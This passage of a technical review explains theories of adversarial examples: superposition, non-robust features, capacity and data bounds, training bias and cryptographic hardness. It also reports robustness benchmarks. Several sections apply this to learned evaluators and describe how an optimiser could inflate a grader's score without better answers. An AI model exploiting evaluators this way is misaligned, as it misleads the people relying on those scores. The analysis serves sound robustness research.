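This is the same sum as in the linear account, with features in place of pixels. Superposition adds a reason why the unwanted weights exist and a quantity that should control their effect. If $M$ features spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, with $M$ at least as large as $d$, and the attacker can change the list of activations by a Euclidean length of $\epsilon$, the largest possible shift in any reading is

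$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{M/d}.$$

With one dimension per feature, this is $\epsilon$, which the attacker gets by changing the feature itself. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, it is $2.24\,\epsilon$.

### Toy networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, first suggested that interference could explain adversarial examples. They used small artificial networks in which sparser features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They acknowledged that compelling theories not involving superposition already existed.

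In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) went further and considered that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them, varying the chance that a feature is active from 100% down to 10%. They then attacked the networks by changing the input by up to a tenth of its average length, and measured how much the reconstruction error increased.

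Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where networks stored features in opposite pairs. Opposite directions overlap as much as two directions can, but the overlap is negative, so activating one feature pushes the reading of the other below zero, and the ReLU at the output sets it to zero. Vulnerability therefore depends on the sign of the overlap as well as the amount.

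Changing how sparse the features are also changes the inputs used to test the networks. Gorton and Lewis acknowledged this but argued that it should work against their result, because with fewer active features an attack has fewer ReLUs to act through. They also ran the experiment in the other direction and found that adversarial training, on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, lowered the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one. Some of the robust networks were more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, which again suggests that how the features are arranged matters.

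### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so they can't be counted directly. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's output as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction that ideally corresponds to one feature. If a layer represents more features, a dictionary of fixed size should reconstruct its output less accurately.

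They trained these autoencoders on activations from four stages of several ResNet-18s, which other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different perturbation budgets. For a given number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpreted this as less superposition and said they could think of no other explanation. But robust networks may discard fine detail, so that their activations vary in fewer ways and are easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. Chen and colleagues' finding that units in robust networks mostly detect simple patterns would fit this explanation.

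Attacked images also activated more dictionary entries than ordinary ones. In the last stage, an iterated attack raised the average number of active entries from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by nudging many features at once. But a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The autoencoders were trained on ordinary images, so the extra entries might partly be a response to unfamiliar input.

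Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness, so they couldn't say how much of a real network's vulnerability to adversarial examples comes from superposition.

### Predicting the attack

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task that lets researchers calculate the best attack and check whether it has changed the true label. Each input lists the amount of evidence for each of several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to compress the list into fewer dimensions than there are classes before it answers.

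Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input, and let $w_j$ and $w_k$ be the directions along which the network reads classes $j$ and $k$. The Euclidean perturbation that most raises the score of $k$ relative to $j$ is

$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

Each piece of evidence changes in proportion to how well its direction lines up with the direction from $j$ to $k$. The largest changes can therefore be in the evidence for classes other than the original answer and the new one.

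Suppose five classes share two dimensions, with their directions spaced evenly around a circle in the order A to E. The input contains 1 unit of evidence for A and 0.4 for E. The table gives the smallest change that brings B level with A.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Change | −0.23 | +0.23 | +0.37 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Evidence after | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.03 |
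| Network's score before | 1.12 | −0.01 | −1.13 | −0.69 | 0.71 |
| Network's score after | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.21 | −0.69 | −0.21 |

A still has twice as much evidence as any other class, so the right answer is still A, but any further step makes the network answer B. The attack changes C and E the most. Raising C helps because C's direction is closer to B's than to A's, and lowering E helps because E's direction is closer to A's. Gorton and Lewis similarly attribute the static-like appearance of real perturbations to the combined effect of many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target.

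Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to compare this formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations scored about 0.

A good search should match the formula with or without superposition, because the network is linear and the formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this form. Removing the superposition gives stronger evidence than this match. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the right answer. In another test, the researchers kept one class perpendicular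 to the rest during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

### Why attacks might transfer

Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so the formula gives the same best attack for two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation. Stevinson and colleagues argue that correlations in the data push separately trained networks towards the same pattern of overlaps.

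To test this, they varied which kinds of evidence tend to appear together. With independent evidence, networks that started from different random weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. This could explain why Szegedy and colleagues' perturbations worked on a network trained on the other half of the digit dataset, since both halves contain the same correlations.

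An independent replication in 2026 found the same trends in the toy networks but some different numbers. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, robust accuracy was 50.4% instead of the 31.0% originally reported, which the replicators attributed to training for four times as long. With 10 classes in 5 dimensions, it was 70.5% instead of 87.2%, because they used a stronger attack. With 5 classes in 5 dimensions, where no features have to overlap, it was 97.3% instead of 92.0%, so the networks without superposition were almost completely robust.

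The replication also gave different results on how correlations shape the features. Stevinson and colleagues proposed that features which often appear together move apart because this reduces interference between them. In the replication, this happened only when the network had spare dimensions. When it had too few, strongly correlated features collapsed onto a shared direction.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

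For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They added a narrow layer just before the output, so that the ten CIFAR-10 classes had to share between two and ten dimensions. For each successful attack, they measured how much it changed each class's score. They compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the original and new classes. For instance, when an attack changed a prediction from "truck" to "car", it also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

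The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual pushes. The last two columns give the share of ordinary accuracy that remained under attacks with $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.01 and 0.05. Those two columns come from an earlier version of the paper, which used a slightly different transformer.

| Dimensions | Ordinary accuracy | Correlation | Accuracy kept at 0.01 | Accuracy kept at 0.05 |
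|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 | 61.7% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 | 69.6% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 | 77.0% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 | 81.8% | 10.5% |

Some of the correlation is almost automatic. With two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so an attack can hardly raise one score without moving the others predictably. The correlation describes how the attack spreads through the last layer, but it doesn't explain why such a small change to the pixels moves that layer so far.

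Overlap between the classes seems to play only a small part in the network's vulnerability. With ten dimensions, the class directions don't need to overlap, yet the larger attack still removed about 90% of the network's accuracy. Squeezing the classes into two dimensions raised that loss to about 95%. The experiment controls only the last layer, however, so earlier layers may plausibly still hold many features in superposition.

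Shared overlaps between classes may also help attacks to transfer, but many attacks transfer without them. In the earlier version, about 39% of attacks at the larger budget transferred between transformers with two-dimensional bottlenecks, compared with about 25% between those with ten dimensions. The explanation may also work less well for very accurate networks. A transformer pretrained on millions of other images reached close to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the order of its class directions varied randomly from one run to the next.

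A network can also crowd its features into fewer dimensions without an added bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with increasing weight decay and counted how many dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the layer. The count fell from 29 to 6, while the correlation between predicted and actual pushes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may therefore make networks vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin instead expected weight decay to protect a network by reducing the tilt of its boundary. Both effects could occur in the same network, and the correlation alone doesn't show which is larger.

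### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training sometimes increases superposition.

They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly the dictionary entries share the total activation. If entry $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$, the number of effective features is

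$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Four entries with equal shares count as 4 features. If one entry has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, the four together count as only 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of units in the layer gives the measure of superposition. On toy networks, where the overlaps are visible in the weights, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the value calculated from the weights.

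Bereska and colleagues then trained many networks against attacks of different strengths. On tasks with two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to a factor of two. On tasks with ten classes, it usually reduced the number, by as much as 60%. The effect also depended on network size. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while networks with 512 gained them even on tasks with ten classes.

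In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the late layers disappeared. They concluded that a network becomes robust by adding features when it has spare capacity and by dropping them when it doesn't.

These results contradict the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. They may still be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 results. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is much harder than CIFAR-10, so the same design could have enough dimensions for CIFAR-10's features but too few for ImageNet's. The two papers also measure different things, and neither measures overlap directly. A robust network might have more features but arrange them so that they interfere less harmfully, as the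 opposite pairs did in the toy networks.

Bereska and colleagues advise against treating their figures as literal counts, since they depend on the autoencoder's training. They also couldn't explain some patterns, such as why mild adversarial training added features in three-class tasks while stronger training removed them.

### Which features a crowded network drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that a network without enough room for all its features drops the non-robust ones, which leaves fewer to pack in. The experiment uses toy networks like Gorton and Lewis's, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 and labeled them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and labeled them non-robust. At all four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. An ordinarily trained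 network dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

The perfect match is largely due to the set-up. A weak feature can never exceed 0.2, and the perturbation budget is roughly five to seven times that, so an attack can easily overwrite any weak feature. Dropping a weak feature also adds little to the loss, because the loss is a squared error and a strong feature counts 900 times as much. Elimadi describes the weak features as only an approximation of non-robust ones, since the network reconstructs numbers rather than classifying. In photographs, a non-robust feature may be faint but still useful for predicting the label.

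### Vulnerability without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. An earlier version of their paper included a vulnerable network without superposition, which they had trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network got every test sum right, using sines and cosines of the numbers, which it represented in perpendicular directions. Small changes to its internal code for one of the numbers could still make it give the wrong answer.

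Goodfellow and colleagues' softmax regression has no hidden layers where features would have to share dimensions, and its input has 784 pixel dimensions for only ten classes. A one-step attack still fooled it almost every time. This is evidence against the idea that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples in general, but superposition could still be an important cause in large networks, which have many more features to store.

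### Capacity and the number of features

Under this explanation, vulnerability should fall as a network gains capacity relative to the number of features it needs. A larger network helps only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. In the formula for evenly spread features, doubling both leaves $\sqrt{M/d}$ unchanged.

Stevinson and colleagues doubt that scale alone will remove superposition. A long tail of concepts seems to be useful for a task as broad as predicting internet text, and a larger model can represent more of them. Autoencoders for larger language models also need larger dictionaries. Stevinson and colleagues cite evidence that larger models tend to be only slightly more robust without adversarial training, which fits this view. A developer could instead force a network to represent fewer features, but Elhage and colleagues predicted that this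 would hurt performance. Bereska and colleagues' results are more encouraging because their wide networks became robust while gaining features.

None of these papers tests learned evaluators, so the implications for them are inferred. Suppose an evaluator's last layer represents 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, and one of those features is the quality of an answer. The overlap between quality and any other feature is typically about 0.03, positive or negative. If an ordinary answer activates 50 other features at strength 1, they change the quality score by only about 0.2 points, because the positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. If an optimiser activates 500 features that all have positive overlaps, it raises the score by about 15 points.

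In the off-manifold account, the optimiser used traits that never appeared in the training answers. In the superposition account, every trait may be common in those answers, and only the combination is new. Collecting more ordinary answers would therefore help little, even if they covered every trait thoroughly.

An evaluator has an advantage over a classifier with a thousand classes because it produces only one score. Training could in principle keep the quality direction perpendicular to every other feature in the last layer, which would use up only one dimension. But the network computes quality from features in earlier layers, and those would still overlap. A large evaluator for a narrow task might have enough dimensions to represent all the features it needs without overlap, but one that grades answers on any subject probably would not.

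An evaluator without superposition could still have adversarial inputs for other reasons. For example, the evaluator that scored cake recipes by their sugar has only one feature, so it has no other features for that one to overlap with.

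## Whether a robust model exists and whether training finds it

A network could be vulnerable because no accurate classifier for its task is robust, because a robust one needs more parameters or data than the network had, or because training finds a fragile solution when a robust one was available. The explanations differ on which of these is the cause. If networks fail because they use non-robust features, much of the cause lies in the task. If they fail because of superposition, they are too small for the number of features they store. If they fail because of tilted boundaries, untrained directions or dimples, the cause is mostly how training works.

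### Whether the task rules it out

If some cat pictures were almost identical to some dog pictures, no classifier could label both correctly and also ignore small changes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether this happens in four image datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each image, they found the closest image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any single pixel value ($L_\infty$).

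| Dataset | Smallest distance between a test and a training image | Smallest distance between two training images | Usual perturbation budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

(They left out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.) All these distances are more than twice the budget. Yang and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists whenever classes are separated like this. For two classes, cats and dogs, it uses the sign of

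$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{dogs}) - \mathrm{dist}(x, \text{cats})}{2r}.$$

If every cat image is at least $2r$ from every dog image, a cat image that moves by less than $r$ is still closer to the cats than to the dogs. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, or about 27 steps on the 255-step pixel scale, compared with the usual perturbation budget of 8 steps.

However, the formula uses the distance to every possible cat, and a training set contains only some of them. A test cat could be closer to the nearest training dog, at 0.22, than to the nearest training cat, at 0.3. The proof shows that a robust classifier exists if the classes are separated, but not how to learn one.

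Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that accuracy and robustness can be incompatible. In their example, as Yang and colleagues describe it, one feature gives the right label most of the time, and many others each carry a little information. Suppose the first feature is right 95% of the time, and each of another 10,000 features averages 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the sum of these 10,000 features is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each value by 0.06 can make them look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier can therefore exceed 95% accuracy only by using features that the attacker can reverse.

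Yang and colleagues replied that the classes in this example overlap, whereas image classes are separated by far more than the attacker's budget. But a finite sample from the example would also appear well separated, because two inputs with 10,000 features almost always differ a lot in at least one of them. Among 50,000 random inputs, even the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 60 times the budget. Applying the same measurement to the example would therefore wrongly suggest that it has no trade-off.

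Humans are better evidence that a robust model exists. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, point out that humans seem to be efficient and robust classifiers on natural tasks, though not perfectly accurate ones. Current networks also haven't reached the limit of any trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%.

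The separation argument counts against the strongest version of the non-robust features account, in which robustness always reduces accuracy. Networks could still rely on non-robust features because those features are easier to learn. The argument also covers only inputs near natural images, and the classifier in its proof labels every picture of static as either a cat or a dog.

Some theorems show that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions when each class is spread widely over the space of images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examined one by Shafahi and colleagues, which applies to any classifier that assigns less than half of the space to a given class. The share of that class's images that are either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of an adversarial example is at least $1 - U e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}/(2\pi\epsilon)$, where $U$ is the class's highest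 density. If the class fills the space evenly, $U$ is 1, and at least 99.3% of its images are misclassified or within distance 1 of an adversarial example. But real classes occupy a tiny part of the space. For food photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, estimates imply that $U$ is above $10^{1000}$ for a typical class. The theorem then gives no guarantee for changes shorter than about 28, which is more than the typical distance between two pictures of random static. High dimension may still make attacks easier, but these theorems don't show that it makes them inevitable for photographs.

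### The number of parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small model cannot fit noisy training data smoothly. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output changes between any two inputs. For a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow,

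$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise. To keep the constant near 1, the model needs about $nd$ parameters, although about $n$ are enough just to fit the data.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Any one such function therefore matches $n$ random labels with probability only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

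Handwritten digits have 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, and multiplying the two gives an estimate of 47 million parameters for a robust model. Because the images vary in far fewer than 784 ways, Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which lowers the estimate to between 0.9 and 9 million. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

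Bubeck and Sellke count about 14 million images in ImageNet. If the effective dimension is 2,000, a robust network would need 28 billion parameters (14 million times 2,000), while the largest robustly trained networks in 2021 had at most about a billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small, but called this highly speculative. The parameter estimate depends almost entirely on the dimension, and they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would require only 560 million parameters.

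The result also depends on their assumption about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a later extension from squared error to common classification losses.

The law supports explanations based on limited capacity, such as superposition, but it doesn't guarantee that a large network will be robust. Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters suffice for a robust fit by placing a small bump around each training input, with the right label as its height. This model resists attacks on its training inputs, but it can't classify new ones because its output is zero outside the bumps. A limit on the slope protects mainly against adversarial inputs close to natural ones, as in the linear account.

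### The number of training examples

Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. Degwekar and colleagues describe the task Schmidt and colleagues studied as telling apart two high-dimensional Gaussian distributions.

Suppose each input has 10,000 values. Each value averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5, and the learner has to find out which class has the higher average for each value. The simplest method multiplies each training example by its label (1 or −1) and uses the average as the weights. With a single example, the weights are mostly noise, but the classifier still gets over 99.9% of new inputs right because the noise cancels out. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 exploits every error in the weights at once and makes the classifier wrong on almost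 every input. With ten examples, the weights are accurate enough that the classifier gets over 99% right even under attack.

Other work by Bubeck and colleagues, which Degwekar and colleagues cite, shows that if computing time doesn't matter, the number of extra examples needed grows at most in proportion to the dimension. For images, that could still be a factor of thousands.

Adversarially trained networks seem to be much less robust on new images than on their training images. Going by Yang and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10, one such network withstood attacks on 93% of its training images but only 44% of test images. It had enough parameters to be robust on the images it had seen. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data matters a lot.

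However, more data may not be enough unless the training objective also changes. In the Gaussian example, ordinary training eventually corrects all the weights because the data vary in every direction. But Stutz and colleagues found that more images hardly helped ordinary networks against unrestricted attacks. This fits the off-manifold account, in which some directions contain no data to learn from.

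### Fragile solutions that training prefers

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that training can end at a fragile network even when a robust one exists. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and nearly perpendicular training examples. Earlier theorems about untrained networks left open whether training would remove this fragility.

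For example, suppose there are 50 breeds of cat and 50 of dog, and each breed has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. A typical image lies at distance 1 along its breed's direction. One network has a "cat" unit that adds up the image's positions along all 50 cat directions, and a "dog" unit that does the same for dogs. A typical image of a Siamese cat scores 1 for cat and 0 for dog. If an attacker moves the image by −0.01 along every cat direction and by 0.01 along every dog direction, the cat score falls to 0.5 and the dog score rises to 0.5. This change has a length of only 0.1, although the nearest typical dog image is 1.41 away.

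A network with a separate unit for each breed could ignore such small amounts. Training prefers the first network because its weights are smaller. If training continues after every example has the right label, it tends towards a solution that keeps the total squared size of the weights low while giving each example a clear score. In this example, the two summing units need about a seventh of the total that 100 separate units need. (Training can stop at a solution that isn't the smallest possible, but Vardi and colleagues' proof covers those too.)

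The general result considers $m$ training examples whose inputs have $d$ dimensions and length $\sqrt{d}$. A robust network exists that withstands changes proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, but training converges to one that fails under changes of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. The theorem holds for a hidden layer of any width, but it requires the number of examples to be roughly equal to or less than the number of dimensions. In experiments, the same perturbation worked on almost all examples in much larger datasets.

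Frei, Vardi and colleagues removed that limit for clustered data in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). They proved that the trained network is accurate on new inputs but vulnerable to adversarial perturbations of them. The result again holds regardless of width, so a network can have more than enough parameters and still be fragile.

In both papers, one perturbation works on every input (up to sign) and depends only on the data, so it transfers to any network of this type trained on the same data. This supports a form of the linear account, since many tiny changes add up. The result also shows that adversarial examples don't require superposition, because the breeds' directions don't overlap.

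Each breed's direction is a robust feature by itself, and the fragile feature appears only when the network adds these directions together. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent learns such averages on this kind of data. They conjecture that real networks also combine robust features into fragile ones, in more complex ways. If so, some non-robust features come from training rather than from the data.

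### When training finds the robust solution

Li and colleagues proved that finer labels can solve the problem. A network trained to identify the breed, rather than just "cat" or "dog", learns each direction separately, and combining its outputs gives a classifier with the best possible robustness, up to a constant factor. They also found that finer labels improved robustness on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

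Changing the hidden units can help too. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) replaced the ReLU with a version that raises its output to a power. With a power of 3, a movement of 0.01 towards a dog breed contributes only 0.000001, so small amounts no longer add up. The paper proved that a network with one such unit per breed withstands changes of up to about 0.71, half the distance between two breeds, but only conjectured that training finds this network. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) then proved that training finds an optimally robust classifier for perpendicular clusters, without adversarial training.

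These results contradict the idea that ordinary training must produce fragile networks. But they only cover networks with one hidden layer and data that, unlike photographs, falls into perpendicular clusters.

Even when training heads towards a robust solution, it may take too long to get there. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a network with two hidden units trained on two examples, at −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0. They proved that gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but for almost every starting point the distance left shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. At that rate, a boundary that is off by 0.1 after a thousand steps is still off by 0.05 after a million and 0.025 after a trillion.

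This supports Haldar and colleagues' view that networks can be fragile because training stops too early, but it suggests that simply training for longer is a poor remedy.

Adversarial training changes which solution the network approaches. For linear classifiers, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that adversarial training at any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest robust margin, whereas an earlier proof required extremely small steps. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024), Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues found that both the optimiser and the network's design can significantly affect how robust an adversarially trained model becomes.

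### When finding a robust classifier is computationally hard

There are also tasks where no practical training method could find the robust classifier. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) used cryptography to build such a task. One class contains random strings of bits. The other contains strings from a generator whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the two prime factors of a certain large number. An extra bit at the start of each string reveals its class.

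The extra bit is an extreme example of a non-robust feature, because a classifier that reads only that bit is always right until an attacker flips it. To withstand this attack, a classifier has to distinguish the two kinds of string themselves, which is easy if it has the prime factors and infeasible otherwise. A robust classifier exists, because someone could build the factors into it, but no efficient method can learn one from examples.

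Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the robust classifier in this example is efficient only if the attacker changes a small, fixed number of bits. They used error-correcting codes to build a task whose robust classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. Their proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They based another task on the difficulty of solving equations that contain random errors (learning parity with noise or learning with errors). They also described tasks where every robust classifier is too slow to use. Those tasks require only functions that are hard to compute on average, with no cryptographic assumption.

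Some of these assumptions are safer than others. The problem behind the first proof is closely tied to factoring, and a large enough quantum computer could factor efficiently. Learning with errors is a safer assumption because nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm for it, and several post-quantum encryption standards rely on related problems. If factoring turned out to be easy, the proof based on one-way functions could still hold.

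Hardness of this kind probably doesn't explain why image classifiers fail. Degwekar and colleagues proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their strong sense, then the task can be used to build a one-way function, a basic tool of cryptography. They would be surprised if ordinary photographs provided one, so they suggest that an efficient way to train robust classifiers for natural tasks may exist but remain undiscovered.

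Computational hardness can also protect a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a task where adversarial examples may exist but an attacker with limited computing power can't find them. This is the only result here that directly concerns what a limited search can find. The construction modifies the learning problem, and whether anything similar is possible for image classification remains open.

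Checking whether a network is robust is also hard. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* notes that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method that works for every network is known or expected. But if a network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, a guaranteed minimum for its robust accuracy is easy to calculate.

### From classifiers to evaluators

None of these papers studies learned evaluators, and the separation argument applies poorly to them. Two images of different animals are far apart in pixels, but a correct answer and a wrong one can differ only by the word "not". An evaluator therefore has to respond to some very small changes, and would get worse if it ignored all of them.

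The results about training seem more relevant to learned evaluators. Suppose developers train an evaluator on a single overall rating for 100 kinds of request, each with its own signs of quality. If the evaluator adds up all the signs regardless of the request, an optimiser can raise the score of a poor proof by adding hints of good poetry, good code and the other kinds of quality. By analogy with Li and colleagues' result, training on a separate rating for each kind of quality might teach the evaluator to distinguish them. Making the evaluator larger might not help.

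The cryptographic example suggests a problem that is harder to fix. An evaluator that grades programs could learn to judge them by their comments if, in its training data, programs with hidden flaws usually also have careless comments. Once an optimiser tidies the comments, the evaluator has to detect the flaws directly, which for some programs may take more computation than it has.

Even a provably robust network can have adversarial inputs far from its data. In the robust network that Vardi and colleagues construct, each hidden unit responds to one training example. If the examples are perpendicular, multiplying an example by $t$ gives an output of about $2t - 1$ times its label. For a positive example, the output is 1 at $t = 1$, matching its label, but 199 at $t = 100$. An optimiser maximising this output as a score could therefore raise it without limit by increasing $t$.

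## What the most robust image classifiers show

Theorems don't establish how close training can get to a robust classifier in practice. For over a decade, researchers have trained networks to resist attacks, and the best of these networks still fail often.

### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Bunzel surveyed, tests each network with AutoAttack and lowers its score if someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network got 93.68% of unaltered test images right and 73.71% under attack at a budget of 8/255. Bunzel reported 75.28% under attack for another network, but a stronger attack lowered that to 73.10%. On ImageNet, the best network that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list in *RobustBench*, the software package behind the leaderboard, got 78.62% of unaltered images right and 59.68% under attack at the smaller budget of 4/255.

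Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The best score was 44.0% in 2018, 65.9% in 2020, 71.1% in 2023 and 73.7% in 2024. The leaderboard lists no CIFAR-10 network from after 2024.

### A forecast from 2024

The current leader comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who asked whether scale alone would solve the problem. They adversarially trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million computer-generated images, and fitted a formula to the results. For generated images of perfect quality, it is

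$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $L$ is a loss that combines ordinary and adversarial performance, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

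Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. That is hundreds of millions of times what their best network needed. They expected better training methods and network designs to help, but not to solve the problem completely.

So far, progress has been about as slow as they forecast. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% with a different kind of network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their result is not on the leaderboard. A gain of 1.3 percentage points is weak evidence about whether the ceiling is at 90%, because the forecast extrapolates far beyond any network anyone has trained.

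Wu and colleagues also showed how much these networks depend on extra data. One of their transformers had a robust accuracy of 56.9% when they trained it only on the real CIFAR-10 images, and 73.8% when 90% of the training images came from a diffusion model. They used a weaker attack than AutoAttack for this comparison. The improvement supports the view that learning a robust classifier takes far more examples than learning an accurate one.

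### Images that people also misjudge

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that nobody could reach 100% accuracy under attack, because some attacks within the budget change what the picture shows. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. To check their suspicion, they had three members of the research team and GPT-4 label the attacked versions of those images.

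The three people got about 64% of them right on average, 25% lower than their average on the unaltered versions. If they had also got the other 7,371 images right, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one who felt confident, gave it the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else. The other invalid images didn't clearly show anything.

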